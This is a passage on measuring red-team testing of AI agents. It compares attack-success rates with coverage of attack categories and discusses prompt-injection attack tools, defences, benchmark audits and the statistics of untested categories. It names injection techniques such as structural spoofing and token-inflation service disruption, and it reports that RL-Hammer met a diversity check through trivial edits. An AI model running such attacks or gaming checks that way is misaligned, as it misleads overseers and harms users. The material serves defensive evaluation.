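If the budget stays fixed, a larger taxonomy leaves fewer attempts for each cell. Pal and colleagues saw the same effect when they classified 275 hospital admissions by primary diagnosis: about 95% of the admissions fell under a diagnosis with fewer than five cases. Zhang and colleagues warn that a large taxonomy can divide a budget too finely for reliable estimates, and suggest choosing a broad branch first and then a category within it.

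Pairwise testing is a compromise that Ugarte and colleagues borrow from software engineering. The team makes sure that every pair of values appears together in at least one attack, rather than trying every combination of harm, style and persuasion. There are 84 pairs of harm and style, 70 of harm and persuasion, and 30 of style and persuasion. Each attack covers one pair of each kind, so the team needs at least 84 attacks, and 84 are enough if it rotates the persuasion techniques so that each one is paired with every harm and every style. That is a fifth of the 420 possible combinations. With eight languages as a fourth axis, 112 attacks cover every pair, compared with 3,360 for every combination.

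The 84 attacks leave 336 three-way combinations untried, and a weakness that needs one particular harm, style and persuasion technique together may well be among them. Ugarte and colleagues also allow for three-way testing, which would cover all 420 cells on their three axes. *RACC* (2026) applies pairwise coverage inside the model. It checks which pairs of safety-related features the test prompts activate together, on the reasoning that complex attacks often exploit uncommon combinations. This avoids arguments about how to label an attack, but the testing team needs access to the model's internal activity, which a bank that rents a model usually doesn't have.

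Some evidence suggests that a balanced set of tests finds more unsafe responses. With equal numbers of prompts, Ugarte and colleagues' tool found nearly twice as many as a fixed dataset. But the tool also used recent news and examples of prompts that had already worked, so the difference can't be attributed to balance alone.

### An audit of public benchmarks

Researchers can use a matrix to check a whole field, just as a red team can use one to check its own log. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) did this for public benchmarks in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*. They started with 932 papers from 2023 to early 2026 and used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract every attack that could be carried out after training by a model's users or through its inputs. This produced 6,366 mentions, many of them the same attack under different names. The character-string method GCG, for example, appeared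 under 29 names in 376 papers. Merging the duplicates left 2,521 distinct attacks.

Iyer and colleagues sorted these into a taxonomy with 507 leaves, its most specific entries. Attacks from the papers fall under 401 leaves. The researchers added the other 106 from security literature and their own reasoning about possible threats.

They then placed each leaf in a matrix with four rows and six columns. The rows are the attacker's aims, taken from STRIDE, a standard list of threats in software security. The columns are the defences an attack gets around. For instance, an obfuscated attack gets past input filters, while a cross-modal one uses images or sound to avoid safeguards built for text. An attack on model internals interferes with the model's own computation. The researchers separate the first two aims by asking whether the attack succeeds when the model *writes* something harmful or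 only when it *does* something.

The numbers below are leaves. H marks cells that HarmBench tests, and I and A mark those that InjecAgent and AgentDojo test.

| Aim | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass safety training | 78 (H, partly) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H, partly) | 0 | 13 |
| Hijack the system or its tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 |
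| Extract information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 |
| Disrupt the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

These three main benchmarks cover 6 of the 24 cells, or 25%. Without the two cells that HarmBench covers only partly, they cover 4, or 17%. Iyer and colleagues checked three more benchmarks (AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT) and found that they added no new cells.

Of the three main benchmarks, HarmBench tests whether a model can be made to write harmful things, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent can be made to obey planted instructions. HarmBench shares no cells with the other two, but InjecAgent and AgentDojo test exactly the same pair of cells, so the paper is wrong to describe the three as having no overlapping cells.

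None of the six benchmarks has a standard test for service disruption, in which an attacker makes a system slow, expensive or useless. One published attack made reasoning models generate up to 46 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that providers charge for) while their answers stayed correct. All six benchmarks judge only the content of the reply, so they would not detect this attack. Adding prompts wouldn't fix this, because a benchmark for service disruption would also have to measure token count, delay and cost.

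### Cells or leaves

The same audit gives about 80% coverage if one counts leaves instead of cells, because the six covered cells contain 78 + 108 + 125 + 53 + 45 + 0 = 409 of the 507 leaves. Researchers have written mostly about bypassing safety training, so that row holds 377 leaves, and HarmBench covers four of its six cells.

| Unit | Reached by the three main benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
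| Cells | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| Aims (rows) | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Defences (columns) | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| Leaves in covered cells | 409 of 507 | 81% |

Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells, because the number of leaves reflects how much researchers have published on a subject, not how dangerous it is. Their objection to counting leaves is sound, since service disruption has only 27 leaves but can leave a company with a huge bill. The 80% figure is also misleading because it counts every leaf in a cell as soon as a benchmark tests anything there. HarmBench has 18 attack methods, so it can match at most 18 of the 364 leaves in its four cells.

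Counting cells also has a problem, because it gives the same weight to disguised attacks on safety training, which have 125 leaves, and disguised attacks on service, which have one. Five cells have no leaves at all. Iyer and colleagues say two of these would need an attack that beats two defences at once, but they keep all five in the denominator. Excluding all five changes the result only slightly, to 5 of 19, or 26%.

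The choice of rows matters more. Splitting a row can raise the percentage, although Iyer and colleagues write that splitting rows or columns can only lower it. Suppose they split the first row into violent and non-violent harms, and HarmBench tested its four kinds of technique on both. The benchmarks would then reach 10 of 30 cells, or 33%, with no new tests. Merging rows also changes the figure, and a team that wants a higher one can combine its untested categories. If the bank merged its three empty rows into one called "advanced attacks", its test coverage would rise from 5/8 to 5/6. The empty row for service disruption is a more reliable finding than the 25%, because it stays empty however one divides the other rows.

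All four authors work for Palo Alto Networks, which sells its own scanner and so could benefit from gaps in free benchmarks. They also designed the matrix, whose dimensions they call "design choices, not natural kinds". The matrix has at least one visible flaw, since its cell for extracting information through indirect injection has no leaves even though InjecAgent alone contains 544 test cases for it.

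Their checks on the sorting were fairly reassuring. Two experts who independently classified 115 attacks chose the same cell for 86%. When a second language model reclassified 200 attacks, it agreed with the first on the row for 94.5% and on the cell for 80.5%. Sorting errors would change the leaf counts but not the 6-of-24 figure, because the researchers placed the benchmarks by hand. The audit leaves out private test suites, which may cover more, and stops in April 2026.

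### Attacks missing from the list

The bank's list has no row for service disruption either. Test coverage counts only the categories on the list, so the red team could complete its tests in all eight and report 100% test coverage without ever trying to run up the bank's computing bill.

Iyer and colleagues' data give some idea of how quickly new attacks appear. Of the 6,366 mentions, 1,173 (18.4%) were attacks that the paper presented as its own invention. That share was 14.7% in late 2024 and 20.4% in early 2026, so there is no sign that invention is slowing. The share was higher for service disruption, at 34.3%.

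The denominator of the 18% figure counts every time a paper mentions an old attack, so famous methods push the rate down. The figure therefore isn't the share of attacks missing from the taxonomy, although the paper at one point treats it as the share that extends it. Of the 2,521 distinct attacks, 1,133 (45%) were still considered new after review. But all except 161 of the 2,521 fitted an existing leaf, and when the researchers read those 161, they found no new type of attack. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because some leaves are very broad. The one for altered images includes 126 different attacks. If a category is broad enough, nearly any new attack will fit it, and the team's coverage won't change even though it has never tried that attack.

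A team can instead estimate from its own results how much it has yet to see. The *Good-Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, uses the kinds that have turned up exactly once:

chance that the next success is of an unseen kind ≈ f₁ / n

Here f₁ is the number of kinds seen once and n is the total number of successes. Suppose an analyst sorts the bank's 22 successes by the exact trick that worked and finds 11 tricks. One trick accounts for five successes, two account for three each, three for two each, and five for one each. The estimated chance that the next success will use a trick the team hasn't seen work is 5/22, or about 23%.

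This makes sense because if we set aside one of the 22 successes at random, there is a 5 in 22 chance that it is the only one of its kind, and we would not have found that kind from the other 21. The next success is in nearly the same position relative to all 22, so the chance that it is of a new kind is also about 5 in 22.

A related formula, Chao1, estimates the total number of kinds. It adds a correction to the number already seen, using f₂, the number of kinds seen exactly twice:

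total kinds ≈ kinds seen + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁² / (2 × f₂)

For the bank this gives 11 + (21/22) × 25/6, or about 15 tricks, of which four have yet to appear.

Both estimates are rough with so few successes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an error bound for the Good-Turing estimate that holds for any mix of kinds. With 10,000 independent samples, the estimate is within about five percentage points of the truth at 95% confidence. With 22, the bound is more than 100 points, so it is uninformative.

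Software testers have much larger samples. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied these methods from ecology to fuzzing, in which a program feeds software millions of random inputs. He treated each path that an input takes through the software as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs to an image-reading library, 447 paths had appeared exactly once. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives a chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would find a new path, or one new path roughly every 142,000 inputs. After 24 hours the chance had fallen to about 8 in 10 million, and a tester could reasonably have stopped.

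The estimate of the total was less accurate. At 12 hours, the Chao1 estimate was about 1,430 undiscovered paths. After a full week, fuzzing had found only 448 more, and the estimate had fallen to 16.

### Why attackers break the estimate

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that each success is an independent draw from one fixed mix of kinds, but red teams don't work that way. If the bank's team finds a trick that works and uses it successfully 40 more times, the estimate falls from 5/22 to 5/62, or 8%. If its manager forbids reusing tricks, all 22 successes are of different kinds and the estimate is 100%. The number of undiscovered tricks is the same in both cases.

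*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes this problem for programs that choose new inputs based on earlier results. Ecologists have ways to correct for it when they search more intensively where they have already found something, and software testers can compare predictions with later discoveries during the test. Böhme's fuzzer also learned from its results, and the estimates still became more accurate as it tried more inputs, but they missed sudden breakthroughs. Ten minutes into one test, the forecast for five minutes later was 71.7% of the code, but the fuzzer reached 83.3%. A human red-teamer who learns a new method could cause the same kind of jump, and there would be far fewer attempts from which to correct the error.

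A team could reduce the bias by setting aside part of its budget for attacks drawn at random from a fixed pool and applying the estimate only to those. The result would still describe only that pool. Böhme limits the statistics for fuzzing in the same way, to inputs the fuzzer can generate. An outside attacker chooses from a different pool and has good reason to try what the bank's team left out. If the team never tries to disrupt the service, its log will contain no such attacks, and the Good-Turing estimate can fall to zero while that weakness remains.

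## Can a red team score a high success rate and still test little?

It can. Suppose the bank's red team makes another 100 attempts with hidden instructions, and 45% succeed, as before. The pooled rate rises from 5.5% to 13.4% (67 of 500), but the team has still tried only five of its eight categories, and attacks still succeed in only four.

A team that wants a high success rate has a reason to do this, and automated attackers can do it without anyone intending it. Suppose an attacker has two techniques, one that works 60% of the time and one that works 40% of the time. It uses them equally in the first round, then divides each new round's attempts in proportion to each technique's successes in the previous round. The better technique gets 60% of the attempts in the second round, 69% in the third and 98% in the eleventh. The success rate per round climbs from 50% to almost 60%. The weaker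 technique still works 40% of the time, but the attacker now rarely tries it. A third technique left out of the first round would never be tried, because it would have no successes to count.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes similar feedback in RL-Hammer, a tool that trains a language model to write prompt injections. The model writes several candidates for each situation and earns a reward for each one that makes the agent carry out the attacker's task and still finish the user's. Training then makes text like the rewarded candidates more likely, so once one formulation works reliably, the model explores fewer alternatives.

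An attacker's success rate can rise without this narrowing. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), one attacker's first-try success rate rose from 4% to 42% during training without a reduction in diversity. Another's rose from 0% to 38%, and its diversity stayed just above the threshold the researchers had set in advance for a reduction.

### Four searches compared by technique

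AutoPI, the automated red team that Damianakis and Psounis built to find many kinds of working prompt injection, shows how far attack-success rate and coverage can diverge. Its taxonomy has six classes, including structural spoofing, obfuscation and social engineering, divided into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. In a full sweep, AutoPI tries one fixed attack, has a language model write an injection for every sub-technique, and rewrites each failed injection up to three times. That allows at most 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts per scenario.

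The 949 scenarios come from AgentDojo, and each one pairs a user's request with an attacker's goal. Damianakis and Psounis also ran several rival attackers on these scenarios. Climbing the Hill trains its attacking model by trial and error before the test, and PIMiner builds a library of strategies beforehand. A third rival, AutoDojo, doesn't support the largest group of scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 labeled the techniques by reading the first successful injection from each scenario three times, without knowing which attacker had written it. A technique counted if Claude found it in at least two of the three readings.

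The target here was Qwen3.6-35B, an open model.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked | Sub-techniques that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 of 34 | 38 of 132 |
| AutoPI, rewriting one known attack | 68.2% | 20 of 34 | 35 of 132 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 of 34 | 48 of 132 |
| AutoPI, full sweep | 42.9% | 31 of 34 | 78 of 132 |

For the success rates, each attacker could use at most as much computing power as the full sweep, counting any training. The technique counts come from a longer test in which the rivals had more computing power than that, so these counts probably favour the rivals.

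Climbing the Hill broke almost twice as many scenarios as the full sweep, with ten fewer techniques. Over 99% of its successes used one form of social engineering. Together, the sweep and the three rivals succeeded at least once with each of the 34 techniques. The 13 techniques missing from Climbing the Hill's successes therefore expose real weaknesses in this model that readers can't see from its 84.1% success rate.

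The two AutoPI rows are the cleanest comparison, because both searches used the same program and the same model to write attacks. With 529 attempts per scenario, rewriting the known attack broke 67.0% of the scenarios and the sweep broke 42.9%. But the rewriting search had found all 20 of its working techniques by the 100th attempt, and after that it only broke more scenarios. The sweep had found 24 by then and went on to find seven more.

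Claude Haiku 5.5 was much harder to attack. Of 97 scenarios, the sweep broke six, Climbing the Hill and PIMiner broke five each, and the fixed attack alone broke four. The sweep's successes used nine techniques, Climbing the Hill's used seven, and PIMiner's used four. Damianakis and Psounis describe the sweep's success rate as 20% to 50% higher than the other methods', but that is a difference of one or two scenarios. The sweep also had up to 529 attempts at each scenario, while Climbing the Hill had 100. With so few successes, neither metric clearly separates the attackers.

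AutoPI writes its attacks from the same taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis use to score them, which could inflate its coverage. To check for this, they compared attackers on 98 successes each against Qwen3.6-35B, and the sweep's lead over PIMiner shrank from nine techniques (31 against 22) to about two and a half (22.9 against 20.4). They also set the taxonomy aside and measured how much the attack texts differed. The sweep roughly tied with PIMiner when one language model judged similarity and trailed when another did, but it led with both models on the scenarios that the fixed attack hadn't broken. The sweep's extra breadth seems real, but smaller than the original nine-technique lead.

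AutoPI also stops at the first success in each scenario, so it never tries later techniques where an earlier one works. Obfuscation comes near the end of the sweep, so its success count is probably too low.

### Exploring and exploiting

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an automated red team only follows up known leads or only looks for new ones. The tool, also called ASPIRE, plans each test as a combination of a harmful consequence, an injection method and a place where the agent will read the injection. Each distinct combination that works counts as one unique vulnerability. One language-model "expert", Explore, proposes tests of new combinations, while another, Exploit, confirms and extends promising ones.

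| Experts used | Tests that succeeded | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Someone choosing between the first two by success rate would pick Exploit, which found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities as the other. Part of the gap comes from the experiment's design, because Exploit on its own could use only the candidates from an initial scan of the agent's tools. Using both experts, as in the last row, gave a higher success rate and found more vulnerabilities than using either alone, so a team doesn't always have to give up one result for the other.

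He, Mitra and colleagues also measure how concentrated the vulnerabilities are, using the *Gini-Simpson index*. This is the chance that two of them, drawn at random, belong to different categories:

index = 1 − sum of n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here n is the number in each category and N is the total. A team can apply the same formula to its successes. The bank's 22 successes are split 4, 6, 3 and 9 across four categories, for an index of 0.74. After the extra 100 attempts with hidden instructions, the split is 4, 6, 3 and 54, and the index drops to 0.34. Success coverage is 4/8 in both cases, so it doesn't reflect the change.

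ASPIRE's own results include a milder example. On AgentDyn, a second benchmark, tests succeeded more often with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as the attacking model than with the stronger Gemini 3.7 Flash (42.3% against 37.8%). But the vulnerabilities Flash-Lite found overall were concentrated on fewer kinds of harm (an index of 0.475 against 0.736).

### Why a defence can lower the rate and close nothing

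Suppose the bank's engineers can make only one repair, either the earlier one for hidden instructions, which cut the success rate of those attacks to 30%, or one that stops encoded-text attacks completely. Either repair lowers the pooled rate over the original 400 attempts to 4.75%. Attacks still work in four categories after the first repair, but in only three after the second. The first may still be the better choice, since it lowers the success rate in the worst category, but the pooled rate doesn't distinguish between the two repairs.

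ASPIRE's tests of three published defences show the same thing. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so the model can recognise it, and PIGuard uses a classifier to detect injections. MELON reruns the agent with the user's task hidden to see whether it still takes the same action.

| Defence | Tests that succeeded on AgentDojo | Unique vulnerabilities | Methods that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 96 | 6 |
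| Spotlighting | 45.9% | 89 | 6 |
| MELON | 51.0% | 78 | 6 |
| PIGuard | 42.0% | 84 | 6 |

PIGuard lowered the success rate most, while MELON removed the most vulnerabilities but barely changed the rate. None of the three defenses stopped any of the six methods.

A method counts as working if it succeeds even once, so a defence only lowers the count if it makes a method fail almost every time. If a defence cuts a method's success rate from 40% to 20%, an attacker with 20 independent tries still has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

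The six methods are broad, and a finer list might have shown that the defences stopped some variants. ASPIRE also ran a new search against each defence, so some of the differences may come from the search rather than the defence. With Spotlighting, for example, the success rate on one group of tasks rose from 35.4% to 47.7%.

### Training on near-copies

Developers train models to resist the attacks that red teams find, so a narrow search can produce a model that resists only a narrow range of attacks. He, Wang and colleagues retrained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on standard attacks and on new ones from RL-Hammer, whose attacks clustered around two templates. After the retraining, a family of attacks that the model hadn't seen in training succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7% before it.

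Damianakis and Psounis cite this result as evidence that concentrated training data harms a defence. But in the same experiment, training on clustered attacks made the model more resistant overall, although less resistant to one family. Averaged over the unseen fixed attacks, the success rate fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and an adaptive attacker's rate fell from 57.5% to 40.0%.

He, Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker an extra reward for strategies that its earlier successes hadn't covered. They trained defenders on the attacks from five successive phases and tested them with another unseen attack. With the extra reward, that attack's success rate fell from 50% to 20%. Without it, the rate rose from 20% to 25%. These trends suggest that variety helps, but the run with the extra reward started with a much weaker defender, and the final rates are only five points apart.

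*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a later comparison of two attack tools by researchers at the same three universities. PISmith broke 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers retrained Qwen3-4B separately on each collection and tried three unseen attacks on both versions. The most effective of these hijacked the version trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other version in 11 of 40.

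The 95% intervals, about 33% to 63% and 16% to 43%, overlap, but the larger collection also produced the weaker defence in three of the study's four set-ups. The researchers attribute the weaker defence at least partly to repetition. But by their own measure, both collections added little variety after the early part of training, so variety may not explain the whole gap.

*Active Attacks* (2025) tested two attack methods, GFlowNet and a more varied one, each against a model trained on the other's attacks. The model trained on the more varied attacks blocked GFlowNet's, but the model trained on GFlowNet's attacks let through about 30% of the more varied ones.

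OpenAI has had to deal with narrowing in its own automated red team. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) want an attacker that varies its style, because varied attacks make better training data. In early experiments, an attacker trained against a single model often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Training against many models with different weaknesses helped. Attacks aimed at one of nine models didn't always work on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each target. The researchers judged the variety of the final system's attacks by reading them, which is sensible but makes comparison with other tools difficult.

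Google rewards its automated red team for fundamentally different manipulation techniques rather than new wordings, according to Damianakis and Psounis, who cite Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). They say Google hasn't published its list of strategies or any coverage figures.

They also link Claude Opus 5.5's problem with pasted text to a gap in training. They cite Anthropic as saying that learning to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to obey injections in pasted text.

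Rewarding variety also carries risks. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), penalizing attacks that resembled a reference set slightly lowered the attacker's success rate on the kinds of task used in training and raised it on others. With different training settings, the same penalty made training collapse, and the attacker rarely succeeded even on the kinds of task it had trained on.

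### The case for the success rate

Variety matters much less if the bank wants to know how easily one determined attacker could get in, because that attacker needs only one technique that works. Climbing the Hill broke 42.6% of the AgentDojo scenarios on its first attempt, about as many as AutoPI's sweep broke with up to 529 attempts. A bank that saw only the sweep's results would badly underestimate the danger from a skilled attacker with one good technique.

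But searching for successful attacks doesn't always find the strongest one. Damianakis and Psounis describe a Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, with 150 attempts at each. When the attacker had to use one particular form of structural spoofing, the model withstood it in only 36%. The restricted attacker did better, so the general search had not made full use of that technique. Even a team that cares only about the worst case therefore needs to try a range of techniques.

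Coverage is also easy to inflate with trivial variants. RL-Hammer includes a check meant to force variety, but its developers reported that the tool satisfied the check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text, according to Zorz. Counting techniques instead of wordings avoids this, because an old technique written in capital letters doesn't add to the count.

Technique counts can also mislead because an injection that combines five techniques gets credit for all five, even if only one of them made the attack succeed. On a second, smaller benchmark, Damianakis and Psounis compared attackers on eight successes each. PIMiner covered 16.9 techniques on average and AutoPI's sweep covered 8.8, but each PIMiner injection had about five technique labels, while each sweep injection had fewer than two. To find out which techniques matter, a team could remove them one at a time and repeat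 the attack.

ASPIRE counts vulnerabilities even more loosely, because it counts an old method in a new place as a new vulnerability. All 96 vulnerabilities used the same six methods. If each needs its own repair, 96 is a fair measure of the work ahead. But if one change to how the agent handles untrusted text would fix most of them, 96 overstates how many different weaknesses the agent has.

### Which metric should lead

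The choice depends on what the team has to decide.

| Decision | Leading metric | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent can face determined attackers | Success rate of the strongest attack | State the number of attempts |
| Whether a defence helps | Success rate, followed by the methods that still work | Use the same attacker and budget before and after |
| Which attacks to use for training | Success coverage by technique | Remove near-copies first |
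| Which attack tool searches more widely | Success coverage by technique | Use the same target and equal numbers of successes |
| What the red team should try next | Test coverage | Fix the list and the minimum number of attempts |

A team with enough money can run both kinds of search. AutoPI's two strategies together succeeded in 70.6% of the AgentDojo scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B and covered 32 of the 34 techniques, at 1.75 times the computing cost of the sweep alone. On a smaller budget, the bank could first make a minimum number of attempts in each of its eight categories, then spend the rest on the ones where attacks succeed most often.

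## Why is an untested category a risk and not a pass?

The bank's red team never attacked the agent over a long conversation or in a language other than English, and it never tried to make the agent misuse its tools, so those three rows of the log are empty. Nobody at the bank knows whether such attacks would work, and reporting either a pass or a failure would be wrong. But customers and criminals can already use all three routes, so the bank has a risk it hasn't measured.

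### Zero successes in zero attempts

A success rate is the number r for which successes = r × attempts. If 20 attempts produce no successes, r must be 0. With no attempts, the equation becomes 0 = r × 0, which is true for every r, so 0/0 is undefined.

If a dashboard shows 0% for tool misuse, which was never tested, the category looks the same as data extraction, where the agent resisted all 20 attempts. If someone sorts the table by attack-success rate, untested categories appear among the best defended. A blank cell is more accurate, but it is easy to overlook beside a 45% in red.

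The difference between 0 out of 20 and 0 out of 0 shows up in the 95% upper bound.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 0 | 100% |

If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attacks in a row all fail is (1 − p)^n. When n is 0, that equals 1 for any p below 100%, so an empty log is no evidence against even a very high success rate. The lower bound is 0% in every row of the table, so an untested category could also be perfectly defended. The upper bound falls fastest at the start, by 74 points over the first ten failed attacks and by 12 over the next ten.

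### The mean and the minimum

The three untested categories also make the bank's overall figures uncertain. If attacks never work in those categories, the mean over all eight is the 7.25% calculated earlier. If attacks always work in them, each category adds 100 to the sum of 58, and the mean is 358/8 = 44.75%. The true mean could be anywhere in between, even if the five measured rates are exactly right.

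Neither extreme is likely, but the bank can't avoid the problem by reporting the mean of the tested categories, 11.6%, as the figure for the whole agent. Leaving out the untested categories gives the same result as assuming that each has a rate of 11.6%. That may be a fair guess, but a reader who sees only the percentage won't know that it depends on one.

A mean also matters less to an attacker, who can pick the weakest category. Damianakis and Psounis express this with a minimum. Let R(c) be the share of scenarios in which the target survives a best-effort attacker who may use only attacks of class c. If a red team tests only some of the classes, then

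minimum of R over the tested classes ≥ minimum of R over all classes

This holds because the full list contains every tested class. Adding the untested classes can lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. The two sides are equal only if the team tested the weakest class or one tied with it.

In the bank's log, the agent resisted 55% of the attempts with hidden instructions and at least 94% in each of the other tested categories. These are rates per attempt, and a best-effort attacker with many tries would push them lower. The minimum over all eight categories can't be higher than 55%, and it may be much lower once the team tests the remaining three.

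If the team had chosen its five categories at random, three of the eight would be untested, and the chance that the weakest category was among them would be 3/8, or 37.5%, before anyone saw a result.

### Why teams skip categories

Red teams don't choose categories at random, and they tend to skip those that are new, expensive or hard to score. At the bank, a long conversation might take a tester half an hour, and attacks in Polish need a judge who reads Polish. To test tool misuse, the team needs dummy accounts so that a payment can go to the wrong place without anyone losing money.

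The same obstacles can slow down defence. To train a model to resist an attack, a developer needs examples of the attack and a way to score the model's responses. A new attack has few examples, and training is slow if the outcome can't be scored automatically. Service disruption, the row that stayed empty in Iyer and colleagues' audit, probably has this problem.

Some evidence suggests that tests omit techniques that attackers use. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the benchmarks researchers usually use to evaluate agent defences cover only two to four of the six classes in their taxonomy. Attackers facing a live defence used structural spoofing, obfuscation and social engineering far more often than those techniques appear in curated test data.

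If each of the bank's empty categories were twice as likely to be the weakest as each tested one, the chance that the weakest went untested would be 6/11, or 55%. But a skilled red-teamer may start with the categories that look weakest and leave those that seem safe for later, which would put the chance below 37.5%. It therefore helps to know why each empty category was not tested.

### What testers found in the gaps

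Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) provides a measured example in the test of Gemini 3.8 Flash described earlier. The general attacker had an attack-success rate of 40%, and the attacker restricted to turn injection, a form of structural spoofing, had a rate of 64%.

Anyone who treated the general result as a measurement of turn injection would have been 24 points too optimistic. Turn injection may not have been completely untested, since a general attacker is free to try it. A category can go nearly untested even when the search was supposed to include it, and logging the technique used in each attempt would reveal this.

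Damianakis and Psounis cite an even larger difference in an experiment on GPT-4o, a much older model, where presenting the same data leak in a different way raised the leak's success rate from 0% to as much as 100%.

Text that users paste into a chat is one example. In July 2026, the prompt-injection section of Anthropic's card for Opus 5 had headings for external red-teaming, coding, computer use and browser use, but none for pasted text. In September, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 5.5 was weak against prompt injection in pasted text. According to Digital Matters, the Opus 5.5 card describes this as a regression from both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

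Anthropic could make that comparison only if it had also tested the older models, so the missing heading in July doesn't prove that nobody had tested that category. But customers who relied on the published headings had no reason to think of pasted text as a separate route of attack.

The results for other routes would have misled them as well. On a benchmark run by Gray Swan, Opus 5.5 tied with Fable 5.1 for the lowest prompt-injection success rate of any model tested. Digital Matters gives a plausible reason the routes differ. When a model fetches a web page with a tool, the software labels the text as a tool result. Pasted text arrives inside the user's own message, so the model must work out from the wording alone which parts are the user's request.

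Outsiders find such gaps too. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack against auto mode, which Anthropic relies on to protect users of its coding agent from prompt injection. Rehberger says the attack works 80% of the time.

These cases became known because someone found a weakness. A team that tests a previously untested category and finds nothing has less to publish, so the known cases make untested categories in general look more dangerous than they are.

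AutoPI's tests of Claude Haiku 5.5 found few new failures where earlier tests had left gaps. The full sweep broke only two more of the 97 scenarios than the fixed attack alone, so nearly all the techniques that the fixed attack left untested added nothing for this model. AutoDojo doesn't support the 40 "workspace" scenarios, which leaves a large gap in its results. When Damianakis and Psounis ran the sweep on Haiku in those scenarios, it broke none of them. If the scenarios are independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate of such attacks is about 7%.

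Even against Qwen3.6-35B, a much weaker target, 54 of the 132 sub-techniques did not appear in any of the sweep's successful injections. Some of them may still be dangerous, because the sweep may have stopped before it reached them. Fragmentation, rewording and emotional appeal never worked for the sweep, but each worked for at least one rival attacker.

### Unknown and weak

The bank shouldn't record its three untested categories as failures, because many such gaps turn out to be harmless. Entering 100% for each would give a mean attack-success rate of 44.75%, which is as unfounded as the 7.25% it gets by entering zeros.

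The two kinds of row also need different work. Hidden instructions are a known weakness, so engineers can study the nine successful attacks and repair the cause. Long conversations are untested, so there is no known weakness to repair yet. The sensible next step is to attempt some attacks, because an engineer who built a defence now would be guessing what attack to defend against.

Some rows fall between the two and give partial information. Data extraction had no successes in 20 attempts, so its rate is probably below 14%. For pasted text, Opus 5.5's customers know that the model got worse, but not by how much. A bank that used the model for customers' letters would still have good reason to test pasted text first.

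### Evidence from similar categories

The strongest argument for worrying less about an untested category is that results from the tested categories are evidence about it. All eight categories involve the same model, with the same training and some of the same safeguards. If attacks rarely work in most of the tested categories, a success rate of 2% in the untested one seems more likely than a rate of 90%.

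Bayesian statistics can put a number on this. The bank's analyst treats the eight true success rates as draws from one population and describes that population with a Beta distribution, as Feng and colleagues did for goals. The five measured rates have a mean of 11.6% and a standard deviation of about 19 points. A Beta distribution with α = 0.2 and β = 1.5 comes close to both. Its mean is

α / (α + β) = 0.2 / 1.7 = 11.8%

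This distribution is the analyst's forecast for an empty category. After each new attempt, the analyst updates it by adding 1 to α for a success or 1 to β for a failure. If ten attempts all fail, β becomes 11.5 and the mean drops to 0.2/11.7, or 1.7%.

| | Borrowing only | Borrowing, then ten failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected success rate | 11.8% | 1.7% |
| Rate that the category is 95% likely to be below | 59% | 9% |
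| Chance that the category is above 10% | 30% | 4% |
| Chance that at least one of three such categories is above 10% | 66% | 12% |

Borrowing lowers the upper limit on the attack-success rate for an untested category from 100% to 59%. Any one of the three untested categories probably has a rate below the 10% threshold that the bank used earlier. But if the three rates vary independently, the chance that at least one exceeds the threshold is about two in three. Even on this fairly generous model, the bank can't treat all three as passes.

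The model also lowers the earlier figure of 37.5% to about 24%, which is the chance that at least one untested category is worse than 45%. The figure drops because the team has now seen that one tested category is very weak, so an untested category is less likely to be worse.

The forecast assumes that the categories are interchangeable, so an untested category differs from the tested ones only in having no attempts. The bank can check this assumption by leaving out one of its results and forecasting it from the others. Suppose the team had never tried hidden instructions. The other four rates are 2%, 6%, 5% and 0%, with a mean of 3.25% and a standard deviation of 2.75 points, and the same method gives α = 1.3 and β = 39. The forecast for hidden instructions would be about 3%, with a 95% chance of being below 9%.

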